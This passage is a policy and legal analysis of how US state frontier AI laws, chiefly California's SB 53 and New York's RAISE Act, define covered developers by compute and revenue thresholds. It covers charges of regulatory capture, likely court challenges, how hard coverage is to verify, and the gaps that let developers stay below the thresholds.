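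This time the largest companies disagreed. Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country, while Google and OpenAI opposed it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI argues that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers fear, and it wants other states to follow Illinois.

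Exempting more small companies would not answer either objection. Narrow coverage can remove opposition from the companies it exempts, but those still covered have the most to lose from a demanding law and the most money to fight it. In Illinois they could accept an audit of promises they had already made, but OpenAI and Google are less willing to let an outsider judge their models every four months.

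The House had passed its own version of the economic development bill, without any AI provisions, by 148–2 on July 8. The Senate didn't pass its version until sixteen days later, so the House vote doesn't show that representatives rejected the evaluations. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a compromise on December 3. They have until January 5, 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills die. Governor Maura Healey, whose original proposal did not include the AI provisions, would also have to agree. If the evaluations survive, legislators will vote on them as one section of a large bill, so the vote count will show little about how many of them wanted that section.

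## Do the thresholds target or favour particular firms?

When Anthropic backs a demanding bill that Google and OpenAI oppose, as it did in Massachusetts, people wonder what it stands to gain. They wondered the same about SB 53. That suspicion often gets mixed up with two others, so it helps to give each a name:

- *Targeting:* legislators chose the numbers to catch a few companies they already had in mind.
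- *Capture:* covered companies welcome rules that they can afford and their smaller rivals can't.
- *Shielding:* the revenue threshold protects laboratories that have plenty of money but few sales.

The claims of capture and shielding are hard to reconcile, because critics who allege capture think the laws are too hard on startups, while those who allege shielding think they are too easy on some of them.

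### Targeting

It is hard to find a critic who explicitly accuses either law of targeting particular firms. The best evidence for that charge comes from people who favour narrow coverage. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as "designed to cover the largest AI developers", and Wiener named Google, Meta and OpenAI when he defended the revenue test. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says its own blueprint for regulation is limited to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers".

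Neither state's law names a developer. When Biden's order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model in use had reached it, so nobody could have chosen it to single out existing models, though people could have guessed which developers would reach it first. The revenue threshold looks more suspicious, because California legislators settled on $500 million in September 2025, when they could see which companies were on each side, and nobody has explained the number. Still, they reached it by raising the threshold from $100 million, which would be an odd way to target a particular company, since a higher threshold covers fewer companies. They may have wanted to exempt one instead, but there is no evidence of that either.

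A 2021 Florida law shows how coverage rules can favour a particular firm. It restricted how social media platforms could moderate content, and it applied to platforms with over $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users, unless their owner also operated a large theme park. Legislators plainly had Disney in mind, and they repealed the exemption in 2022 after falling out with the company. The closest equivalent in the AI laws is New York's exemption for Empire AI, a research partnership and the only organization that either law singles out in its coverage rules.

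### Capture

On October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy." Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, was replying on X to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

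When Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026, Fortune (2026) explained it as using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models. This differs a little from the term's usual meaning, which is that an industry has gained control of its regulator.

The economics behind this are sound because much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a small company as for a big one. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that a company like Facebook has the resources to follow more rules and that a company just getting started may not, a remark quoted in Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026). If a framework and its paperwork cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.01% for one with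 $50 billion.

Both AI laws spare companies with less than $500 million in revenue the expensive duties. Clark called Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. In his statement, Amodei cited SB 53's $500 million threshold and said that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

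So how could a law burden companies that it exempts? Sacks's defenders have two answers, and the simpler is that startups grow. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, prefers revenue to compute or training cost as a way of deciding whom to regulate, but its policy newsletter mentions a company that reached a run rate of $500 million in about 15 months, with few employees. (A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.)

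The preceding-year rule softens this by delaying coverage for a growing company. Suppose a frontier developer makes its first sale on January 1, 2026, and its sales grow steadily to a run rate of $500 million a year by the end of March 2027. If sales keep growing at the same pace, its revenue is $200 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, two years after its first sale and nine months after it reached that run rate. The company therefore takes on the added compliance costs only after it has succeeded.

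A legislature can also lower the thresholds later, once it has a law in place and officials to run it. Neither statute prevents this, and Sacks objected in 2026 to a proposed compute threshold of 10^25 operations. So far, though, the only change to the revenue threshold has been California's fivefold increase before passage. Startups have more reason to worry that the duties will grow. Illinois added yearly audits without lowering either threshold, and New York's financial regulator can add reporting requirements by regulation. A startup that expects to cross the thresholds in 2028 can't know what duties it will face by then.

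A fixed compute threshold can also favour newcomers, contrary to the charge of regulatory capture. The Reason Foundation notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, which halves the computation needed for a given capability each time. After three doublings, or four years at that rate, a newcomer could match today's 10^26-operation model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The newcomer would have no duties under either state's law, while the company that reached that capability first would have been covered as a frontier developer throughout.

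Anthropic's conduct is mixed evidence on whether it wanted to burden startups. A low revenue threshold would serve that aim, and the proposal Anthropic published in July 2025 suggested $100 million. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after the bill's threshold had risen to $500 million. Fixed costs would also be a larger burden for Anthropic, relative to its size, than for Google or Meta, which were far larger.

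What Anthropic does gain is protection against other large developers, which can less easily save money by neglecting safety. That is a real commercial interest, but it isn't the one Sacks described, and it doesn't shut out startups. (Sacks has interests too. Gizmodo pointed out that he made much of his fortune investing in technology companies.)

His charge fits stricter rules better than it fits these laws. If developers needed a government license before releasing a model, the delay alone could put a small company out of business, and an exemption for small companies would be harder to defend. By August 2026 he was applying the charge to Amodei's wider ambitions for regulation, which he compared to a DMV for AI.

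### Shielding

The sponsors' side in New York raised the shielding charge against Hochul's rewrite. Diane Dixon, vice chair of California's privacy committee, had earlier raised a version of it in a question to Wiener. The shielding charge has more support in the text of the laws than the other two charges.

Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 and had nothing to sell. If a laboratory like that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, it becomes a frontier developer but not a large frontier developer, because money from investors isn't revenue.

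Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers over both thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment observes. A laboratory without a product does not even have to publish the basic transparency report, because it deploys nothing. The framework and the regular summaries of internal-use risk do cover models used only inside the company, but only large developers have to produce them. The laboratory still has other basic duties, such as incident reporting, but neither act would fine it for breaching them. It could spend years training and using a very capable model without sending either state any routine documents.

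a16z's case for a revenue test is that sales show when people are really using a product and when its maker can probably afford lawyers. That makes sense for harms that customers cause or suffer. It makes less sense for the theft of a model's weights or a model that escapes its developer's control, since either could happen before the first sale. Brookings, a think tank, sees in the thresholds a wish to regulate only systems that pose risks to society as a whole. This is a defense of the compute threshold. The revenue threshold lightens the duties on models that have already crossed the compute threshold, whatever risk they pose.

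The affiliate rule stops the revenue threshold from shielding some developers. xAI, the developer of Grok, is a subsidiary of SpaceX, so it has to count SpaceX's revenue from rocket launches. An independent laboratory with the same budget has no parent company's revenue to count. The laws therefore favour well-funded laboratories that investors back but don't control, though there is no sign that anyone wrote the threshold for a particular laboratory.

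Lawmakers could have used spending thresholds. ARI's blueprint uses $100 million of training spending in the past year instead of revenue. A Michigan bill that the Reason Foundation describes would cover anyone who had spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on any single model. Even Anthropic's July 2025 proposal suggested about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending as another way to identify large developers. California adopted only a revenue threshold.

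### Size thresholds in court

A law that singles out a company isn't always illegal, but it is easier to challenge than a law that applies to every company above a certain size.

The US Constitution forbids states to pass a *bill of attainder*, a law that punishes particular people without a trial. A challenger has to show that the law both singles out identifiable people and punishes them. New York lost such a case in 2002, when a federal appeals court struck down a law that barred Consolidated Edison from passing on to its customers the costs of a 2000 outage at its Indian Point nuclear plant. The court found that the law penalized one company for what legislators thought it had done wrong. Naming a company isn't enough to make a law a bill of attainder. Congress named TikTok in the 2024 law that required its Chinese owner to sell it, but another appeals court found no bill of attainder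 because the law's purpose was to protect national security rather than to punish.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably pass on both points. They name no developer, and having to publish a safety framework is very different from the punishments that courts look for, such as confiscation or a ban from a profession. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld a law denying student aid to men who hadn't registered for the draft, partly because they could still register and get the aid. A large frontier developer can similarly leave the top tier when its revenue falls, but a company that "has trained" a frontier model can't undo that, so a challenger could argue that the basic duties rest on an irreversible act. The court would still have to regard those duties as punishment, which is unlikely.

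A challenge based on *equal protection*, the constitutional rule against arbitrary differences in treatment, is no more promising. For ordinary economic rules, judges uphold a distinction if they can think of any legitimate reason for it, even one the legislature never gave. It therefore hardly matters that nobody explained the $500 million revenue threshold. A judge can suppose that legislators wanted to spare companies that would struggle with the cost of complying, and doesn't ask whether $400 million would have been better.

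The capture charge could matter legally, because federal appeals courts disagree about laws whose only purpose is to protect some businesses from others. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has held that this purpose is not legitimate, while the Second Circuit, which covers New York, has held that it is. The Second Circuit case concerned a Connecticut rule that let only dentists shine a whitening lamp at customers' teeth. Sacks's theory would therefore offer grounds for a legal challenge in California but not in New York. Even in California, a court would need to find that SB 53 had no other purpose, and a revenue test that spares small companies is poor evidence that the law was meant to harm them.

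State constitutions also restrict *special legislation*, laws made for particular people or places. California's constitution invalidates a special statute if a general one could apply. New York's bans private and local bills on certain subjects. Courts generally accept a law as general if it defines a reasonable class, even a very small one. In 1978 New York's highest court upheld a law on financing cultural institutions even though only the Museum of Modern Art could use it at the time. The Empire AI exemption is more vulnerable to such a challenge than either threshold, and a court could strike it down while leaving the rest of the act in force.

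Judges treat an open class differently from a named company for a practical reason. A company named in a statute can do nothing to escape it, while a competitor that behaves the same way is not covered. Legislators can therefore punish an unpopular company without worrying that the rule will reach one they like. They lose that assurance with an open class, because any company that later meets the definition is covered. California's thresholds will apply to any company that crosses them in 2030, including one founded by a legislator's constituents. Drafters can make a closed class look open, for example by limiting it to companies that met some test on a past date, but the revenue test is applied to a new year every January.

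Unlike the two state laws, the White House accord of September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments by the companies that signed it. A company that never signs has no obligations under it, however much computation it uses or revenue it earns.

Courts apply a harder test to size thresholds when a law regulates speech. NetChoice, a technology trade group, helped bring cases against Florida's social media law and a similar one in Texas. The Texas law covered platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. Trial judges in both states treated the size thresholds as a reason for suspicion. The Texas judge noted that legislators had rejected a threshold of 25 million, which would have covered smaller platforms popular with conservatives.

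The appeals courts were less troubled by the size thresholds. The Eleventh Circuit blocked most of Florida's law for other reasons but held that covering only some platforms did not by itself require the strictest review. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law and accepted that the largest platforms were different enough to justify separate rules. In 2024 the Supreme Court set both decisions aside because neither court had properly considered everything the laws applied to. It didn't rule on the size thresholds, so the appeals courts' reasoning may persuade other judges but doesn't bind them.

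The AI laws are in a better position than those were. Nobody has shown that California or New York set the thresholds to punish a developer for its opinions, and the amount of computation used to train a model is obviously related to the laws' subject.

### What opponents have sued over instead

Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026, but the federal government has threatened to. An executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the California and New York laws could be prime targets. States have kept legislating despite the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The order's main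 legal theories are that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with federal rules. Both theories concern whether a state may regulate AI developers at all, rather than which developers it chooses to cover.

The companies' own lawsuits are mostly about speech. On December 29, 2025, xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law forces it to speak, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the case is worth following even though the law is modest, because it previews constitutional arguments against AI regulation. A trial judge refused to block the law, and xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18, 2026, to reverse that decision. The court had not ruled by November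 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013 won't settle whether size thresholds are lawful, because AB 2013 has none, but it could still undo SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. The trial judge applied an intermediate test, and California wants one that is even easier for the state to meet. Lawyers on California's side expect the state to win, but they worry that a broad loss would threaten nearly every disclosure law.

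xAI did make an equal protection claim in a separate suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports. That law's duties on developers apply whatever their size, so this isn't a test of a threshold either. A magistrate judge paused enforcement in April 2026 at the joint request of the parties, according to HR Dive (2026).

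The most useful precedent so far is the litigation over two California climate laws. One requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires companies with over $500 million to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. Business groups challenged both laws on grounds of speech, federal preemption and interstate commerce, but did not make the revenue thresholds a separate claim. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on speech grounds alone. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let the state require companies to report their own emissions and emissions from the energy they buy. The court blocked the rule on emissions elsewhere in their supply chains, as well as the risk reports, which it found require predictions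 and value judgments on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court will hear more evidence.

A frontier developer's basic transparency report, which lists details such as a model's release date and supported languages, looks like the emissions figures that the court allowed. A large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like the climate risk reports. California could answer that SB 53 lets developers choose their own methods, and that a developer is describing its own product and precautions, not its opinion of public policy. If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, the thresholds would become relevant. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children in 2011 partly because the state had not restricted other violent media, which made its stated purpose hard to believe. A challenger could make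 the same argument about SB 53 and cite the Legislature's finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks. The state would reply that it may deal with a problem one step at a time, which the Supreme Court has also accepted.

The risk assessments and frameworks are also the main duties that apply only to large developers. If a court struck them down and left the other duties in place, a company with $50 billion in revenue would have to publish little more about a new model than a startup does.

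## 2026: can anyone tell who is covered, and can a developer stay below the lines?

Under both state laws, the developer normally calculates the revenue figure that is compared with the $500 million threshold. Once there is a figure, such as $480 million, the comparison is easy.

SB 53 supplies a way of judging its own thresholds. In its yearly review of the definitions, California's Department of Technology has to consider three practical questions, set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*:

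- Can a developer tell, before it starts to train or deploy a model, whether the law will cover it?
- How complicated is it to work that out?
- Can anyone other than the developer verify the answer?

The department must aim for definitions that allow earlier, simpler and more verifiable answers. The questions closely follow the criteria that Bommasani and colleagues proposed three months before Newsom signed the bill.

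### Knowing in advance

A developer can quickly estimate the compute for a big training run before it starts from the planned model size and amount of training data. Later training makes the total harder to predict, because both states count it and it may continue long after release.

Suppose a developer has used 8.5 × 10^25 operations on a model by the time it releases it, and each quarterly update adds another 5 × 10^24. The third update brings the total to exactly 10^26, which isn't "greater than" the threshold. The fourth brings it to 1.05 × 10^26, so the model becomes a frontier model a year after its release. If the developer had planned all four updates from the beginning, rather than deciding on each as it went along, it "intended to use" enough computation and was arguably a frontier developer before the first release. The only evidence of what it intended may be in its planning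 documents.

A company near the revenue threshold may not know in advance whether it will be covered, though one with $50 million or $50 billion in sales will. The preceding-year rule fixes a company's status for a whole calendar year, but a training run can last from one year into the next. A company that starts training in October 2026 and releases the model in February 2027 has one status at the start, based on its 2025 revenue, and perhaps another at release, based on its 2026 revenue. In October it can only forecast the 2026 figure. Even on January 1, when the duties of a large frontier developer would begin, it may not know its status for certain, because accountants take weeks to close a year's books.

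### Working it out

Most companies do not need to check their compute or revenue against the thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a company that only uses, hosts, licenses or builds on other people's models is not a frontier developer. A bank whose chatbot runs on another company's model is therefore not one, whatever its revenue. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies that "develop or deploy" frontier models to carry out a "threshold analysis", but this should be short for a company that only deploys them.

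Coverage is harder to determine for a developer whose training compute is near 10^26 operations. Neither California's law nor New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), which has the wording that will apply from January 2027, gives guidance on which operations to count in each stage of training.

Reinforcement learning shows how much can depend on this. The model can generate far more tokens than the developer trains it on, at about two operations each per active parameter instead of six. Take a model with 300 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens of pretraining data. Suppose that in reinforcement learning it generates 40 trillion tokens, of which the developer trains on 5 trillion:

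| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (4.5 × 10^13) | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| Training on selected attempts | 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| Generating all the attempts | 2 × (3 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) | 2.4 × 10^25 |

The total is 1.14 × 10^26 with the last row and 9 × 10^25 without it, in which case the developer has no frontier model. The attempts are part of reinforcement learning in ordinary usage, so the higher figure is probably right, but neither statute settles the point. The definitions also don't mention failed runs or the computation a different model uses to write training material. Ball and Ramakrishnan had raised both as problems in 2025.

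The revenue threshold is also unclear, because neither New York's definitions nor California's, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, define "gross revenues". Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud company, which keeps a fifth. The developer's revenue is $600 million if it books the full price and $480 million if it books only what it receives. Accounting standards have rules for choosing between the two, but the answer depends on the contract's details. A company also has to add the revenue of every affiliate, which is easy for a subsidiary of a listed company but harder for a laboratory whose controlling owner has a dozen other businesses.

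Even specialists make mistakes about the compute threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, wrongly explains FLOPs as operations "per second", as California's committee analysts had done before.

### Checking from outside

Developers don't have to publish their compute totals, so outsiders have to estimate them, often from what they can learn about the hardware. Suppose reporters establish that a company trained a model for 60 days on 50,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second. At full speed the chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. But chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If they averaged 30% of their rated speed, the total was 7.8 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model. If they averaged 45%, it was 1.17 × 10^26, which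 is above it. The reporters couldn't tell which side the model was on, even with every fact they reported correct. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

Cloud companies could check their customers' usage, as Heim and Koessler pointed out, but nobody requires them to. CSIS notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act, unlike SB 1047, put duties only on model developers.

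The states can't see much more than the public can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was writing about whether companies keep their safety promises, but the criticism applies equally to whether they are over the thresholds. California's attorney general can demand records in an investigation, but needs some reason to open one.

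Whistleblowers are hard to rely on here, because SB 53's special protections for them bind only frontier developers. An employee who believes that the company has miscounted its computation, and is a frontier developer without admitting it, would have to prove that it is one to use those protections.

The California Department of Technology doesn't seem well placed to fill the gap either. It collected public comments on the definitions through an online form, reviewed only those received before June 1, 2026, and told people not to include confidential information because it may publish responses with their names. A developer could hardly use that form to disclose its compute totals, and without them the department will struggle to judge whether the 10^26 threshold still describes the frontier.

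Revenue is much easier to verify for listed companies than for unlisted ones. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta publish audited accounts, so anyone can see that they, and any laboratory they control, are above the $500 million threshold. Unlisted companies usually publish nothing comparable. State tax authorities receive figures for gross receipts, but tax law generally keeps them confidential. Press reports are enough to show that a company with billions in sales is above the threshold, but they can't distinguish $450 million from $550 million.

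A developer usually knows its compute early, but nobody else can confirm it. Revenue is easier to confirm, but it may not determine whether a company is covered until after training has begun.

### Who is over the thresholds

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is inconsistent about who the law covers. It reports that no current model meets the compute threshold, which it puts several orders of magnitude above current training runs, but also that about five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

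Revenue alone doesn't bring a company under the law, so if nobody had trained a model above 10^26 operations, or begun to, the law would cover no companies. Brookings seems to have treated revenue as sufficient on its own, since it describes SB 53 as applying to frontier models and "also" to companies with over $500 million in revenue. But that reading can't explain the figure of five to eight companies, because far more companies than that have $500 million in revenue. The figure most likely counts the well-known developers that people expected the law to cover.

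Both counts could be right only if the covered companies were still training their first frontier models, since the laws cover a developer from the moment it starts training. That would require training runs just above the threshold to be under way, and the gap of "several orders of magnitude" that Brookings reported rules this out. Brookings also overstated the gap, since California's analysts had already put the leading models of mid-2024 at about a tenth of the threshold.

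*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies that had published policies on severe risks. Those policies began as voluntary promises, so a company can appear on the list without having trained a frontier model or earned $500 million.

| What the source counted | Number | Companies named |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^26 operations (Brookings) | None | None |
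| Companies under SB 53 (Brookings) | About five to eight | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Companies under the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (MultiState) | Five and not many others | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| Companies with published safety policies, December 2025 (METR) | Twelve | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |

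Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are on every list of names. Better evidence comes from what companies have done under the law. On December 19, 2025, in Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company presented a framework written for SB 53 and referred to "frontier AI developers like ourselves". OpenAI followed with a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, according to the technology site TensorFeed, which describes it as a document for meeting legal requirements, separate from OpenAI's voluntary safety policy. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework, so a company that publishes one to comply with SB 53 is all but declaring itself over both thresholds. (OpenAI's date doesn't prove that it was four months late. Neither state requires a separate document, and a company can rely on an existing policy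 if it has the required contents.)

A company that publishes nothing may be below a threshold, or it may be breaking the law, which is the "null compliance" that Bommasani and colleagues had warned about. Nobody seems to have counted the smaller frontier developers, which don't have to publish frameworks.

### Registration in New York

Unlike California, New York will soon have an official list of registered developers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that must register by January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect. From that day, the state must publish the names of those that have filed.

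The list will show which companies have accepted that they are large frontier developers, but not how they reached that conclusion. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a company must give its names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. For a private company, that means everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or has held one in the past five years. The ownership details could help the state find affiliates whose revenue counts, but the section doesn't require companies to report their revenue or computation.

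The new office can ask for more, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". It could require every registrant to file its compute totals. The office would then learn a good deal, but only about companies that file and so admit they are covered.

The penalties for not coming forward are modest. The fine is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is about 0.07% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million. The company would also owe its unpaid share of the office's costs. The same daily fine applies to a company that fails to correct false information. The penalty clause mistakenly refers to "a large frontier model", a term the act never defines. A court would probably read it as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

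Sharing the office's costs among registrants may do more than the fines to expose companies that fail to register. Suppose the office costs $5 million a year to run and splits the bill equally (the act requires "pro rata shares" without specifying the basis). Ten registrants would pay $500,000 each. If two of them didn't register, the other eight would each pay $625,000, which would give them a reason to report the two to the office.

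New York so far has few staff to determine who is covered. In September 2026, Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment. The attorney general's separate enforcement unit was still hiring in mid-November, according to EconoTimes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, includes which companies should be subject to such policies among the design choices California is still making.

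### Who would gain from staying below

Brookings mentions a worry that companies will stop just short of 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue below $500 million. The incentive to do so varies a lot between companies.

A startup with few sales has little reason to avoid the compute threshold, since crossing it brings only the basic duties and no civil penalties. A company with $10 billion in revenue and no frontier model has much more reason to avoid it, because crossing it brings every duty at once. A developer that has already trained one frontier model would gain less from keeping the next one below the threshold, because its duties as a company would continue.

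Hardly any company would limit its sales to stay under the $500 million revenue threshold. Suppose the heavier duties cost $5 million a year and a company keeps 50 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. It would give up at most $10 million of sales to avoid the duties, so only a company expecting between $500 million and $510 million would consider it. Delaying a customer's payment from December to January would cost less, but it would postpone the duties by a year at most, and the payment would count toward the next year's total.

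### What the definitions close and leave open

The rules on later training, intended computation and affiliates block the most obvious ways to avoid the thresholds. The affiliate rule counts the sales of a sister company even if its only link to the developer is that the same individual controls both.

The laws combine affiliates' revenue but don't mention combining their computation. If two affiliates each did part of the training, the model could be a frontier model even though it was unclear whether either company was a frontier developer. New York's definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which probably covers this case. California's list of definitions doesn't include "person", so a court there would have to reach the same result some other way.

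The statutes also don't specify when two companies must be affiliated for their revenue to be combined. Suppose a retailer with $2 billion in sales buys a frontier laboratory in March 2027. The natural reading is that the laboratory counts its new parent's 2026 revenue and becomes a large developer that month. The laboratory's lawyer could argue that this revenue doesn't count because the two companies weren't affiliates in 2026.

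An earlier text of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, passed the developer's duties to anyone who acquired full rights to a model. The current definitions don't, so a company that buys a finished model without buying its developer may have no duties for that model, since it hasn't trained anything.

Two smaller versions of a large model can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, even if they perform equally well, depending on how the developer makes them. If the developer removes parts of the large model and retrains what is left, it has modified "a preceding foundation model", so the original computation should count. If the developer instead trains a new small model to imitate the large one, the large model's training doesn't count, now that New York has dropped the clause on distillation that Eden described.

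The definition of a foundation model also leaves developers some room to argue that they aren't covered. A developer might claim that a huge model for writing software isn't "designed for generality of output". That argument is weaker if the model can do much besides write software, and a model that can turn written instructions into any kind of program is already fairly general.

European regulators can deal with gaps like these by designating a smaller model directly, as CSIS points out, while California and New York would have to change their statutes.

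No developer appears to have exploited any of these gaps by early December 2026, and Brookings names none that has tried. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that undercounted its computation would do so in private. A model may also be below 10^26 for an innocent reason, because its developer found a way to train it with less computation. Outsiders can't tell whether a company stopped at 9 × 10^25 because the model was good enough or because of the law.

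## 2026: capable models and serious incidents outside the thresholds

A model can advance AI capabilities without meeting the legal definition of a "frontier model." Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had pushed capabilities forward.

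### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan's post was mainly about loss, the prediction error that scaling laws forecast. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his company's loss figures. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss figures and made the disclosure about compute in the same post.

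He didn't name the models below 10^26 operations or give a total for any of them. "Most" could mean anything from just over half of the year's releases to all but one. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that many of them used "considerably less" than 10^26. The same discussion reports a clarification on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic had counted only pretraining.

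It is still unclear whether Anthropic counts operations as the statutes do. It hasn't explained how it treats attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning but never trains on, or a model made by further training an older one. Numerical precision could matter too. Chips perform at least twice as many operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers, but the statutes count every "integer or floating-point" operation equally. A developer that performed 1.6 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers could report them as 8 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers, because both take about the same time on the chip. The reported figure would then be half the actual count, for a model well above the legal threshold. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but its disclosure doesn't exclude it.

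Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less. He had previously estimated that the initial training of an Opus 4 model took 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov follows the subject far more closely than most regulators could, yet if his new guess is right, his earlier estimate was at least three times too high.

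### The legal effect

Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025. In 2026 it finds better training methods and releases a model that outperforms the old one but took only 8 × 10^25 operations to train.

The company is a frontier developer because it "has trained" a frontier model, and its revenue makes it a large one. It therefore still has to publish a framework, send the state summaries of risk from internal use, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the enacted text of SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), ties the content of each duty to the company's frontier models, which don't include the new model.

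| Duty | Older model (3 × 10^26) | Newer, more capable model (8 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Must cover it | May leave it out |
| Transparency report at release | Required | Not required |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Must include any assessment of it | May leave it out |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Required | Voluntary |
| Ban on misleading statements about its catastrophic risk | Applies | Does not apply |
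| California's protection for safety staff who report its dangers | Applies | Applies |

The company would have to publish a new transparency report if it released a substantially modified version of the older model, but it could release the better model without publishing anything. If it had never trained the older model or begun training another one above the threshold, it would have no duties under either law.

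Anthropic is unlikely to be in that last position, because it has already called itself a frontier developer and can't lose that status by training smaller models. It has also long published system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, without a statute requiring them. Under SB 53, a system card counts as a transparency report if it has the required contents. For a model below the threshold, though, the card is voluntary, so Anthropic could shorten it or stop publishing it, and the attorney general couldn't take action under SB 53.

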